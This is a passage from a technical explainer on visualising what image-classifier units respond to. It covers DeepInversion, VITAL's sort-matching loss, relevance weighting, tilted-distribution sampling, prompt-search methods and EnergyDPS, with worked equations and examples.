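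The stored values summarise all the training images together and don't describe ostriches separately, so the class loss has to steer the image towards an ostrich. DeepInversion is therefore still a form of activation maximisation, with a regulariser based on values stored in the network.

This regulariser has a large effect. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues generated images from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a smaller network only on these synthetic images and tested it on real ones. When they generated the images using only the class loss and the pixel penalties, the smaller network reached 30% accuracy. Adding the statistics term raised this to 91%, compared with 95% for the original network. A variant called Adaptive DeepInversion, which makes the images more varied by also rewarding those on which the two networks disagree,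 raised accuracy to 93%.

The images tend to have similar colours and simple backgrounds, such as plain green for grass. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may retain only what it needs for classification, or that the images may resemble each other because they all start from the same kind of noise. They also found that the style changed with the optimisation settings, so a plain green background may reflect those settings rather than the network.

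### Why DeepInversion needs a large batch

The stored variance includes differences between photographs as well as differences within them. Suppose a channel detects wheels, and its average activation is 10 in one photograph out of ten and 0 in the rest. The overall mean is 1, and the differences between photographs alone contribute a variance of

$$0.1\times(10-1)^2 + 0.9\times(0-1)^2 = 9$$

A batch of ten synthetic images can match these values if one image has wheels and nine have none. An image optimised on its own has to match them by itself, which it can do by activating the channel at a strength of 10 over a tenth of its area. This puts a patch of wheel into every image, even images of ostriches. The same applies to every other channel, so an image optimised this way should contain a little of everything in the dataset.

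This example is an inference from the formula, but it fits the evidence. Yin and colleagues used batches of 1,216 images for ImageNet and ran 20,000 updates over two hours on eight graphics processors. When Görgün and colleagues ran the method on ResNet50, FID worsened from 36 to 124 as the batch shrank from 64 images to one.

Transformers usually have no stored statistics to match, because they use layer normalisation, which calculates a mean and variance for each patch and keeps no running average. The convolutional network ConvNeXt does the same. Görgün and colleagues therefore report DeepInversion results only for ResNet50 and DenseNet121. One could calculate the missing statistics from photographs, but the method would then lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need any.

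An image can also match the mean and variance while repeating an object. Yin and colleagues assume that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which these two numbers describe completely. But a channel with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four positions has a mean of 1 and a variance of 3, and so does one with the values −0.73, −0.73, 2.73 and 2.73, which has two peaks instead of one, as it might if an object appeared twice. (Negative values are possible because batch normalisation usually comes before the step that sets them to zero.)

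Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, argue that the distribution of real activations is usually much more complicated than a Gaussian. Görgün and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they inspected the activations of their own networks. In the pathology study, a distance measure that assumes a Gaussian distribution for each class agreed with the pathologists hardly better than chance, and Gustav and colleagues think the Gaussian assumption was probably the cause.

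### VITAL's procedure

VITAL compares all the values in each channel and has no class loss, so the choice of photographs determines which class the image shows. For a class visualisation, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 50 random training photographs of the class as reference images.
2. Run them through the network. For each channel in the selected layers, sort each photograph's activations from smallest to largest, and average the sorted lists over the 50 photographs.
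3. Start with a random image of 224 by 224 pixels.
4. Shift the image slightly at random, run it through the network and calculate the sort-matching loss for each selected layer.
5. Add total variation and L2 penalties, and update the image with Adam at a learning rate of 1.0.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{VITAL} = \sum_l \beta_l\,\mathcal{L}_{SM}^{(l)} + \alpha_{TV}TV(x) + \alpha_{L2}\,\ell_2(x)$$

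where $\beta_l$ is the weight of layer $l$. The pixel penalties have small weights, about $3\times10^{-6}$ for inner neurons, and mainly remove leftover noise. Like MACO, VITAL also makes a transparency map, because parts of the image that the loss hardly affects remain close to the initial noise.

Görgün and colleagues match activations in five blocks of each network. In ResNet50, all five have a weight of 1. In DenseNet121 the last block has a weight of 100, in ConvNeXt the first has a weight of 10, and in the transformer ViT-L-32 the last has a weight of 0.1. The method therefore works with different architectures, but it needs tuning for each one.

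Generating an image takes roughly 40 seconds, including the calculations for the reference images, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. Sorting $P$ positions takes time proportional to $P\log P$, and the program must sort every channel of every selected layer for every photograph. The first convolution of ResNet50 has 64 channels with 12,544 positions each, while the last block has 2,048 channels with 49 positions each.

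### The sort-matching loss

In a channel with four positions, the synthetic image might produce the activations 0.2, 3.0, 0.5 and 2.8, while the sorted reference values are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 4.0. The program gives the smallest reference value to the position with the smallest activation, the next smallest value to the position with the next smallest activation, and so on.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
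|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Rank, from smallest | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Target | 0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Activation minus target | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The loss is the mean of the squared differences:

$$\frac{0.04 + 1.00 + 0.16 + 6.25}{4} = 1.86$$

The synthetic image has two peaks of almost equal strength, but the reference has only one. The loss therefore pushes the activation of 3.0 up towards 4.0 and the activation of 2.8 down towards 0.3. The downward push is two and a half times as strong. Maximising the channel's average would instead have pushed both peaks up equally.

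A gap of only 0.2 determines which peak survives. The program re-sorts the activations at every step, so the order can change early in the search, but once one peak is clearly ahead, the loss tends to widen the gap. Sorting has no useful gradient, so within each step the program treats the order as fixed and calculates the gradient of the squared differences.

### The link to Wasserstein distance

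For one channel and one reference image, this loss equals the squared Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values. This distance measures the least effort needed to turn one set into the other. For two lists $z$ and $r$ of length $P$, it is

$$W_2^2(z,r) = \min_\sigma \frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P \big(z_i - r_{\sigma(i)}\big)^2$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the values. In one dimension, the cheapest pairing matches the lists in sorted order. To see why, take two activations $a \le b$ and two reference values $c \le d$. Pairing them in the opposite order costs more by

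$$(a-d)^2 + (b-c)^2 - (a-c)^2 - (b-d)^2 = 2(b-a)(d-c) \ge 0$$

Swapping two values that are out of order therefore improves the pairing or leaves it equally good, and repeating such swaps puts both lists in order.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) uses a similar procedure to train classifiers that work on several kinds of data, and links it to Wasserstein distances. It also gives a reason for handling each dimension separately: a small number of samples is not enough to match a complicated joint distribution. The last block of ResNet50 is an extreme case, since a single image provides only 49 positions for 2,048 channels.

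The same mathematics justifies averaging the sorted references. Write $z_{(i)}$ for the activation of rank $i$, $r_{n,(i)}$ for the value of the same rank in photograph $n$, and $\bar r_{(i)}$ for the average of these values over $N$ photographs. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\big(z_{(i)}-r_{n,(i)}\big)^2 = \big(z_{(i)}-\bar r_{(i)}\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_n\big(r_{n,(i)}\big)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the synthetic image, so matching the average list is equivalent to minimising the average distance to all the photographs. The program therefore needs to store only one list per channel.

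Sorting each photograph's activations before averaging can preserve peaks that occur in different places. Suppose one photograph has the activations 4, 0, 0, 0 and another has 0, 0, 4, 0, because the object is in a different place. Averaging them directly gives 2, 0, 2, 0, which has two weak peaks. If they are sorted first, both become 0, 0, 0, 4, so the average keeps the single strong peak. But if one photograph has one peak and the other has three, the average of the sorted lists is 0, 2, 2, 4, which matches neither.

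Averaging also explains how VITAL can produce an image of the right class without using the class's logit. In ResNet50, global average pooling follows the last block, and sorting a channel's activations doesn't change their average. If the loss in this block reached zero, each channel average $F_k$ would equal the mean of that channel's averages over the reference photographs. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of these channel averages, so it would also equal its mean over the photographs.

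VITAL should therefore produce a typical level of evidence, not an extreme one. An example from Görgün and colleagues fits this prediction. ResNet50 gave ImageNet's tigers a probability of 86.3% for "tiger" and 13.6% for "tiger cat". It gave VITAL's tiger 86.1% and 13.8%, whereas it gave DeepInversion's tiger 99.8% for "tiger".

### What sorting discards

Sorting removes all information about position. Suppose an ostrich strongly activates a channel in 9 of 49 cells. Nine isolated fragments can produce the same sorted list as one connected ostrich. The loss therefore controls the amount of ostrich evidence in the image but not its arrangement.

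The method ignores layout because it comes from style transfer, which repaints the content of one image in the style of another. Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler (2021), in *In the light of feature distributions*, explain that style transfer treats style as a distribution of activations and tries to separate it from content. Ignoring layout is useful for reproducing a painting's brushwork, but it is a drawback for drawing an object such as an ambulance.

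Matching each channel separately also ignores which features occur together. Suppose a beak channel and an eye channel each have one active position. Their sorted lists are the same whether the beak and the eye are in the same place or at opposite ends of the image.

Deeper layers recover some of this information. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions can respond differently when the beak is beside the eye, so scrambling the parts can change the values in the next layer. The loss then penalises the scrambled image if the references contain properly arranged birds. But this works only for arrangements that affect some deeper channel, and the last block has no later layer to detect how its features are arranged.

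The layer ablation fits this account. When Görgün and colleagues matched only an early block of ResNet50, the image mainly reproduced the right colours and textures. Matching only a later block added shape and structure, but also more high-frequency noise. They found that matching just the first and last blocks was enough to produce good images, although they used all five in their main experiments.

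VITAL's failures often involve layout. On ResNet50, people found "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance" hard to interpret, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the other methods, handles complex spatial arrangements poorly. They attribute the missing local detail and unrealistic structure in images of a Persian cat from ResNet50 and a husky from ViT-L-32 to the distribution-matching loss. But layout cannot explain why the ViT-L-32 images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show the animals. Görgün and colleagues call for a more thorough study of how the choice of blocks and regularisers affects results for transformers.

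### Relevance weighting for inner neurons

To visualise a neuron or channel inside the network, VITAL needs references that activate that unit. It cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks them by the unit's average activation, and keeps the top 50, each from a different photograph.

Most patches that show animal ears may also show grass, and VITAL would reproduce the grass if it matched all their activations.

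Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the target unit before sorting:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}(x) = A^{(l)}(x)\odot R^{(l)}(x)$$

They calculate $R$ with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method. It starts from the target unit's activation and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. Suppose an ear neuron receives an activation of 2 from an ear channel with a weight of 1.5, and an activation of 5 from a grass channel with a weight of 0. The ear channel contributes $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and gets all the relevance. Multiplying each activation by its relevance gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ for the ear channel and 0 for the grass channel. Drawing grass therefore doesn't improve the match.

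Görgün and colleagues show a real case of this in ResNet50. In a picture chosen for a neuron that detects ears, one channel in a preceding block was active on the ears and another on the background, but only the activity on the ears was relevant to the neuron. VITAL's image included irrelevant features when the method matched plain activations, and mostly omitted them when it used relevance. The extra calculations, including those for the references, raise the running time to two or three minutes per image.

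The same approach works for a direction in activation space. The program finds the position where a photograph's activations align most closely with that direction and starts the backward pass there, using the direction's components as the initial relevance. Another adaptation handles units that respond to unrelated things. For example, one ResNet50 channel was active for both burritos and dogs' bodies, and MACO had produced one image that mixed the two. Görgün and colleagues grouped 1,000 patches with k-means and made a separate image for each group.

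VITAL normally leaves relevance out of class visualisations. In a test on "agaric", a type of mushroom, relevance weighting reduced the image to the cap and its colour, and the stem disappeared. According to Görgün and colleagues, people recognise a complete mushroom more easily, but the relevance-weighted image is more faithful to what the network uses. By this account, VITAL's standard class images show parts of the object that contribute little to the classification.

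This correction depends on the attribution method, because errors in the relevance scores would add or remove the wrong features. Görgün and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation, another attribution method, and reported that both methods highlighted the regions most important for classification. They compared the resulting images only by eye.

### Changing the reference images

The supplement includes a test on ResNet50 of how much the choice of references matters. The table gives FID and the shares of images that ResNet50 and CLIP each assign to the intended class. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with text.

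| Reference images | ResNet50 accuracy | FID | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 training photographs | 99.5% | 40.3 | 57.6% |
| 10 training photographs | 99.8% | 48.9 | 62.4% |
| 20 training photographs | 99.9% | 54.5 | 62.9% |
| 50 training photographs | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| 100 training photographs | 99.8% | 59.3 | 65.7% |
| Test photographs | 99.3% | 65.9 | 61.6% |
| With 5 photographs from outside the class | 100.0% | 72.7 | 61.0% |
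| With 10 from outside | 99.8% | 86.7 | 56.2% |
| With 20 from outside | 99.9% | 113.3 | 47.3% |

Görgün and colleagues conclude that about 50 reference photographs are enough, since CLIP's accuracy stops improving there. FID, however, gets steadily worse as the number of photographs grows. This may be because an average of only five photographs keeps more of their individual peculiarities, so the generated images are more varied as a group. Averaging more photographs would remove this variety, and FID is worse for a set of images that is less varied than real photographs.

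The reference photographs also have to be related to each other. When Görgün and colleagues sampled them without regard to class or activation, the generated images lost their coherence. For three classes, they also divided each class's photographs into ten clusters and used the 50 nearest neighbours of each cluster as references. The resulting images fell in different parts of a t-SNE map of the class, so a user can choose which variety of the class to depict. References from the test set also worked, with somewhat worse scores, which suggests that VITAL does not need the exact photographs used in training.

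The corruption test added photographs from outside the class. With 20 of them, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3% and FID nearly doubled. ResNet50's accuracy stayed close to 100%, probably because the logits are averaged. Suppose 50 ostrich photographs are mixed with 20 photographs from 20 other classes, and each photograph has a logit of 15 for its own class and 0 for the rest. The average logit is $50\times15/70 = 10.7$ for "ostrich" and $15/70 = 0.2$ for each of the other classes. "Ostrich" therefore still has by far the highest logit, even though the statistics that shape the image come partly from other objects.

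## Sampling images that a unit responds to

VITAL condenses the statistics of many photographs into one image, but a unit usually responds to many different images, some more strongly than others. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one SAE feature of the vision model DINOv3 at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the images mostly showed green courts with painted lines. At high levels, they always contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Activation maximisation would probably show only the ball. This is a single example, but it illustrates why Zhou and colleagues describe a unit by a distribution of images. They ask how the natural image distribution $p(x)$ has to change for the unit to become active.

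### The regulariser as a prior

Activation maximisation already implies a distribution. Take the usual objective, $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, and define the density

$$\pi(x) = \frac1Z \exp\big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. The logarithm of this density is $s(x) - \lambda R(x) - \log Z$. Since $\log Z$ is the same for every image, the image that maximises the objective is also the peak of the density.

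The density is a product of $\exp(s(x))$, which depends on the unit, and $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$, which doesn't. The regulariser therefore acts as a prior. For the L2 penalty, $\exp(-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2)$ is a Gaussian centred on average grey, with a variance of $1/(2\lambda)$ for each colour value. Under this prior, colour values are independent and usually close to grey. If there is no regulariser, the prior treats all images as equally likely, including static.

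Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used this connection to turn the search into a sampler. Their basic update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log P_c(x_t) + \epsilon_3 n_t$$

where $n_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more like an ordinary image, the $\epsilon_2$ term raises the probability of class $c$, and the $\epsilon_3$ term moves the image at random. Unregularised activation maximisation corresponds to $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3) = (0, 1, 0)$, and an L2 penalty to $(\lambda, 1, 0)$ with a Gaussian prior. Without noise, both versions climb to a peak and stay there. With the right amount of noise, the image keeps moving and visits each region about as often as the density prescribes.

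### Why the most probable image is untypical

The most probable image can be untypical even if the prior is exactly right. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and it has a 60% chance of landing heads each time, the most probable sequence is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Each sequence with 600 heads is less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are vastly more of them.

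The same thing happens with images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Suppose that the true prior is a standard Gaussian, so that each coordinate varies independently around 0 with a variance of 1, and that the unit's score is $\beta x_1$. The density is then

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\Big(\beta x_1 - \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2\Big) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\big[(x_1-\beta)^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + \dots\big]\Big)$$

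This is the same Gaussian, moved by $\beta$ along the first coordinate. At its peak, $x_1 = \beta$ and every other coordinate is zero. In a sample, $x_1$ is close to $\beta$, but each of the other 150,527 coordinates varies with a standard deviation of 1. Their squares add up to about 150,527, so a typical sample has a length of about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$, whereas the peak has a length of 10 when $\beta = 10$.

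Almost no samples fall near the peak. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sample from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has a probability of at most $e^{-9d/64}$ of being shorter than $\sqrt d/2$. Here the bound is $e^{-21{,}168}$.

On average, the samples activate the unit as strongly as the peak does, but they differ from it in the features that don't affect the unit's activation. At the peak, these features take their average values, which gives something like a blank background, whereas a photograph would contain grass, shadows and a horizon. A maximised image can therefore look unnatural even if the search uses a perfect model of natural images.

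This doesn't explain repetition, because the peak in the example has one unusual coordinate and no copies of anything. Copies appear when each one raises the score, as can happen with average pooling.

Stopping the search early helps very little if the image is already near the peak. Zhou and colleagues show that the image still lies outside the region containing nearly all of the probability unless its distance from the peak is comparable to the typical length, which is 388 here. They apply this criticism to activation maximisation in general, including MACO and VITAL. It fits MACO only in part, because MACO's fixed magnitudes keep the overall contrast close to natural, although the phases can still be untypical. It fits VITAL even less, because VITAL doesn't maximise an activation.

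A penalty used by Szokalski and Modrzejewski can be understood as a partial remedy. They optimised the latent of Stable Diffusion, a compressed version of the image whose values roughly follow a standard Gaussian. For SAE features, they added

$$R(z) = |\text{mean}(z)| + |\text{sd}(z) - 1|$$

A latent with $d$ values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, typically has a length of about $\sqrt d$. Along with stronger transformations, this penalty helped produce the cable-like structure mentioned earlier. A typical length does not guarantee a natural image, because random noise has it too.

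### The tilted distribution

Sampling requires a choice of distribution. Zhou and colleagues look for a distribution $q$ whose average score is at least $m$ and which is otherwise as close as possible to $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big]$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is large when $q$ often produces images that are very rare under $p$. The solution is the tilted distribution

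$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

with $\beta$ chosen so that the average score is exactly $m$. To see why, note that $\log(q_\beta/p) = \beta s - \log Z(\beta)$. For any other distribution $q$, one can therefore split the divergence into

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta)$$

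Setting $q = q_\beta$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) = \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. If $q$ has an average score of at least $m$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

The last term is zero only if $q$ is the tilted distribution, so every other candidate is further from $p$.

The average score rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the score, so a program can find the right $\beta$ by trial and error. If the average score under $p$ is already at least $m$, then $\beta = 0$ and the distribution remains $p$.

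Suppose a unit detects birds, and photographs come in three kinds:

| Photograph | Score | Share under $p$ | Share with $\beta = 1$ | Share with $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bird | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Small bird | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Large bird | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |
| Average score | | 0.22 | 1.66 | 3.62 |

The tilt depends only on the score, so images with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. If seven in ten photographs of large birds include a branch, so will seven in ten of the tilted distribution's images of large birds, even if the unit ignores branches. Even a perfect sampler therefore leaves the same ambiguity as dataset examples about whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

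The tilt can also favour several objects over one. Suppose nine in ten ostrich photographs show one bird and score 4, while one in ten shows a flock and scores 8. With $\beta = 1$, flocks make up

$$\frac{0.1\,e^8}{0.1\,e^8 + 0.9\,e^4} = 86\%$$

of the ostrich images. But these would be ordinary flocks, provided that $p$ makes fields of detached heads rare enough to outweigh their high scores.

The sampler of Nguyen and colleagues aims to sample from the tilted distribution with $s = \log P_c$ and $\beta = 1$, which is proportional to $p(x)P_c(x)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of natural images given that they belong to class $c$, according to the classifier.

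### Top photographs as a hard cut-off

Choosing the photographs that activate a unit most also reshapes $p$. It keeps only the images that score above some threshold $m$, which leaves the truncated distribution $p(x \mid s(x) > m)$. For the top nine photographs, $m$ lies just below the ninth-highest score.

Suppose that scores follow a standard Gaussian and the threshold is 3. The images that score above it have an average score of 3.28, and 28% of them score between 3.0 and 3.1. The tilted distribution with the same average is a Gaussian centred on 3.28 with a variance of 1. Of its images that score above 3, only 6% fall in that range. Zhou and colleagues use the term boundary bias for this crowding at the threshold, and they describe the selected images as "just-barely-activated". That description is misleading for the usual top nine. The top nine of a million images would all score more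 than four standard deviations above the mean, so they would be very strong activations, but they wouldn't show how the unit behaves at moderate strength.

The truncated distribution is also sensitive to the exact threshold. Raising it from 3.0 to 3.1 removes 28% of the remaining images. Zhou and colleagues point out that the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is infinite, because the new one gives zero probability to images that the old one includes. This exaggerates the change, since the divergence in the opposite direction is only 0.33. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, when the average score rises slightly from 3.28, the truncated distribution changes at a rate of about 3.5 per unit of average score, nearly nine times the tilted distribution's rate of about 0.40.

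Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on a mixture of four Gaussians in two dimensions, with centres at $(\pm2, \pm2)$ and a standard deviation of 0.8. The score depended only on a point's direction from the origin, rising from 0 in the upper-right direction to 8 in the lower-left direction. Its average under $p$ was 4. They set both methods to the same average score in each comparison.

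| Average score | Method | Share just above the threshold | Distance from $p$ | Change when the average rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cut-off | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilt | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Cut-off | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilt | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Cut-off | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Tilt | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

The share just above the threshold is the fraction of the points above it that exceed it by less than 0.05. The last two columns give total variation distances. At an average of 5, the crowding just above the threshold is almost the same for both methods, but at an average of 7 it is more than twice as strong for the cut-off.

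The tilted distribution also stays closer to $p$ than the truncated distribution throughout, in both KL divergence and total variation. The KL result was certain in advance, because the tilted distribution is defined as the one with the lowest KL divergence from $p$ among a set of candidates that includes the truncated distribution, but the total variation result was not guaranteed. The test confirms the mathematics in a case where $p$ is known exactly, but it doesn't show that people understand a unit better from tilted samples than from photographs.

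Drawing varied images at high activations requires a source of new images, because a dataset contains few photographs with very high scores. Applying the tilt to a dataset gives photograph $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$, and the weights soon concentrate on the highest-scoring photograph as $\beta$ increases. With three photographs that score 10, 9 and 8, and $\beta = 5$, the first gets 99.3% of the weight.

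### Generator networks

Before diffusion models, researchers used generator networks, which turn a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. In DGN-AM, short for Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization, the generator $G$ learns to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations in one layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The search then adjusts the code $h$ instead of the pixels:

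$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[s(G(h)) - R(h)\big]$$

A change in the code alters many pixels together, in ways that the generator learned from photographs. This makes the images much more coherent, but the method still searches for one peak. Nguyen and colleagues found that DGN-AM's images of "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all showed a close-up against a green background. Different random starts produced much the same picture, and the images resembled the nine photographs that activated the class most.

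Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGNs) add a learned prior on the code, based on a denoising autoencoder. This is a network that receives a code with added noise and learns to restore the original. If $D(h)$ is its output and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, then for small $\sigma$

$$\nabla \log p(h) \approx \frac{D(h) - h}{\sigma^2}$$

Denoising moves a code towards codes that are more common in the training data, so the direction of this movement gives the slope of the log-density. The update becomes

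$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\big(D(h_t) - h_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_h \log P_c(G(h_t)) + \epsilon_3 n_t$$

Nguyen and colleagues tried several versions. A denoiser for pixels modelled photographs poorly, and the sampler moved slowly from one image to another. The sampler moved faster with a denoiser for codes, but the images looked much like DGN-AM's. The team then made the generator part of the denoiser, which turned the code into an image and encoded that image again. This gave better images, and the final version produced images of cardoons in more varied settings, closer to a random selection of photographs.

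The sampling only loosely follows the theory. A sampler of this kind with a step size of 1 should add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, but for the version with the separate code denoiser, Nguyen and colleagues set $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and both $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to 0.00001. In theory, these settings give the class far more weight than $p(x)P_c(x)$ does. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the step that accepts or rejects each move, which would correct for the finite step size.

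Even so, images from a generator can reveal what a network has learned. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using DGN-AM to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then removed the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird. This second test matters because the generator alone could have caused the absence of birds in the generated images.

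### Searching for a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffexplainer* that a generator network of this kind confines the search to its training data, and so may hide new biases. The limit is not absolute, since a generator trained on ImageNet objects also produced ballrooms and jail cells when Nguyen and colleagues combined it with a classifier of places. But text-to-image models can produce a much wider range of scenes.

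DiffExplainer uses such a model and searches for a prompt whose images activate the unit. It uses a soft prompt, in which some words are fixed and others are replaced by adjustable vectors that need not correspond to any real word. One optimisation step works as follows:

1. Draw fresh random noise $z$.
2. Pass the soft prompt $t$ through CLIP's text encoder.
3. Let the diffusion model turn the noise into an image $G(z,t)$ that fits the encoded prompt.
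4. Run the network under study on the image and read off the score.
5. Send the gradient back through the network, the diffusion model and the text encoder, and adjust the vectors in the prompt.

Repeating this maximises the average score over all starting noises:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(G(z,t))\big]$$

If the noise stayed the same, the prompt would fit only that starting point and could not produce varied images. Fresh noise gives a prompt that works for many starting points, so a user can generate as many images from it as needed. The backward pass goes through every denoising step, which would take a lot of computation with the hundreds of steps that an ordinary diffusion model may use. Pennisi and colleagues therefore use a latent consistency model, a faster type that needs fewer than ten steps.

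The fixed words let the user ask more specific questions. For example, starting the prompt with "the shape of" steers the search towards shapes that activate the unit. For the class "padlock" in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, the method produced a wood pattern without a padlock. This suggests that the classifier has learned to associate padlocks with wooden doors or similar surfaces.

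Pennisi and colleagues also automated this kind of check. For each class, they take the five most important features of the layer before the class scores and search for a prompt that raises both the feature's activation and the class score. They generate ten images from each prompt and use a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a named object, to measure how much of each image the object fills. If it fills too little on average, they label the feature spurious. The label depends on the segmentation model and the chosen cut-off as well as the classifier, and it could be wrong when the object is present but small.

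*DEXTER* (2025) also optimises a prompt for a frozen Stable Diffusion model, maximising the raw activation for hidden features and the logarithm of the output for classes. According to Zhou and colleagues, it searches over actual words, which makes the result readable but restricts the search further.

Both methods can only reach distributions that some prompt produces. The inequality for the tilted distribution gives the cost of this restriction. Write $p_\theta$ for the diffusion model's own distribution of images. If a prompt produces a distribution $q$ with an average score of at least $m$, then

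$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p_\theta) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

If no prompt can reproduce the tilted distribution, even the best prompt moves the images further from $p_\theta$ than necessary. The extra distance is probably small for a class with a name, such as "padlock", and larger for a feature that responds to a particular mesh at a particular scale.

Zhou and colleagues call this an information bottleneck. The inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions, so we can't use it to judge how severe the restriction is for soft prompts, whose vectors can take values that no word has. The practical evidence of a bottleneck is stronger for DEXTER. In one run on a DINOv3 feature, its best result had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer could activate such features strongly, but Zhou and colleagues judged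 that its images often showed something different from the photographs that activated the features most.

### EnergyDPS, step by step

EnergyDPS does without a prompt and changes the image directly while a diffusion model is generating it. The name stands for energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling. The diffusion model learned from ImageNet photographs to which its developers had added noise,

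$$x_i = \sqrt{a_i}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_i}\;\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean photograph, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $a_i$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $i$ increases. The trained network estimates $u_i(x_i)$, the slope of the log-density of noisy images. To generate an image, EnergyDPS begins with pure noise at the highest level and repeats these steps down to level 1:

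1. Use the diffusion network to estimate the slope $u_i(x_i)$.
2. Predict the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_i + (1-a_i)\,u_i(x_i)}{\sqrt{a_i}}$$

3. Take an ordinary denoising step, which mixes the current image with the predicted clean one and adds a little fresh noise. Call the result $x'_{i-1}$.
4. Run the network under study on $\hat x_0$ and read off the unit's score.
5. Calculate how this score would change with $x_i$, and move the image in that direction:

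$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is a step size and $\beta$ is the strength of the tilt.

The prediction in step 2 removes the estimated noise. Suppose a colour value is 0.6 in the clean image, $a_i = 0.25$ and the noise is 0.5. The noisy value is $0.5\times0.6 + 0.866\times0.5 = 0.733$. If the diffusion network estimates the noise exactly, the slope is $-0.5/0.866 = -0.577$, and the formula gives the clean value, $(0.733 - 0.75\times0.577)/0.5 = 0.6$.

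EnergyDPS measures the score on the predicted clean image because the network under study was trained on photographs, and its response to a very noisy image would mean little. But the program needs to change the noisy image, so the gradient in step 5 passes back through both the network under study and the diffusion model. At each step, the diffusion model makes the image more like a photograph, while the unit's gradient changes it to increase the unit's activation.

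Zhou and colleagues also adapted the score. An SAE feature has one activation at each position of a 16 by 16 grid, and they combine these as

$$s(x) = 0.3 \max_{u,v} f(u,v) + 0.7\,\text{mean}_{u,v} \max(f(u,v), 0)$$

They report that this combination is more stable than the maximum alone and helps to suppress repetitive textures. The maximum may help with repetition because adding equally strong copies of a pattern doesn't raise it, but they don't report each part's effect on repetition. When the score exceeds a preset cap, EnergyDPS switches off the unit's gradient for that step. In effect, it replaces $s$ with the smaller of $s$ and the cap, so raising $s$ above the cap doesn't make an image more probable.

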